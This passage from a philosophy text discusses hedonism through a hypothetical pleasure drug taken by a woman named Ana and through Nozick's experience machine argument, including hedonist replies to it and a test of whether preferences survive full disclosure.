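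Corruption is still possible under hedonism. Wine might lead Ana to report more pleasure than she feels, and her report would then be wrong. A hedonist also cares about the next day, and one who weighted both days equally would still book the dinner to spare Ana the hangover.

By contrast, if the drug really gave Ana 8 points of pleasure nearly every day for the rest of her life, a hedonist would have to call it an improvement, even though Ana had dreaded it.

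The best-known argument against this view is the experience machine, which the philosopher Robert Nozick described in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* in 1974. The machine can give a person any experiences she likes by stimulating her brain. She might seem to write a great novel or make close friends while floating in a tank, and she would believe it was all happening. If only pleasure mattered, she would have every reason to connect herself for life. Nozick expected many people to refuse, because they want to actually do things and be a certain kind of person. If they are right to refuse, something other than pleasure matters.

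Hedonists can reply that people refuse the machine for bad reasons. People may doubt that it would work, or prefer the life they have only because they are used to it. Someone who learned that she had been in the machine all along might hesitate to leave. A refusal also shows only what people want, which may not be what is best for them. These replies weaken the argument, but they don't explain why so many people would still mind if their closest friendships turned out to be imaginary.

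The argument is also weaker against Ana's drug than against the machine, because the drug doesn't have to give her false beliefs. She could have real friends, do real work and enjoy everything more. Someone could refuse the machine because it would fill their life with false beliefs, and accept the drug without being inconsistent.

The machine does suggest another test of an altered judgement, which is whether the person still approves after being told exactly what has happened to her. Ana would still love opera after learning how the course had changed her. A person in the machine might stop being content once she found out where she was. But if Ana were dependent on the drug, she could learn everything about how it had changed her and still want the next dose.
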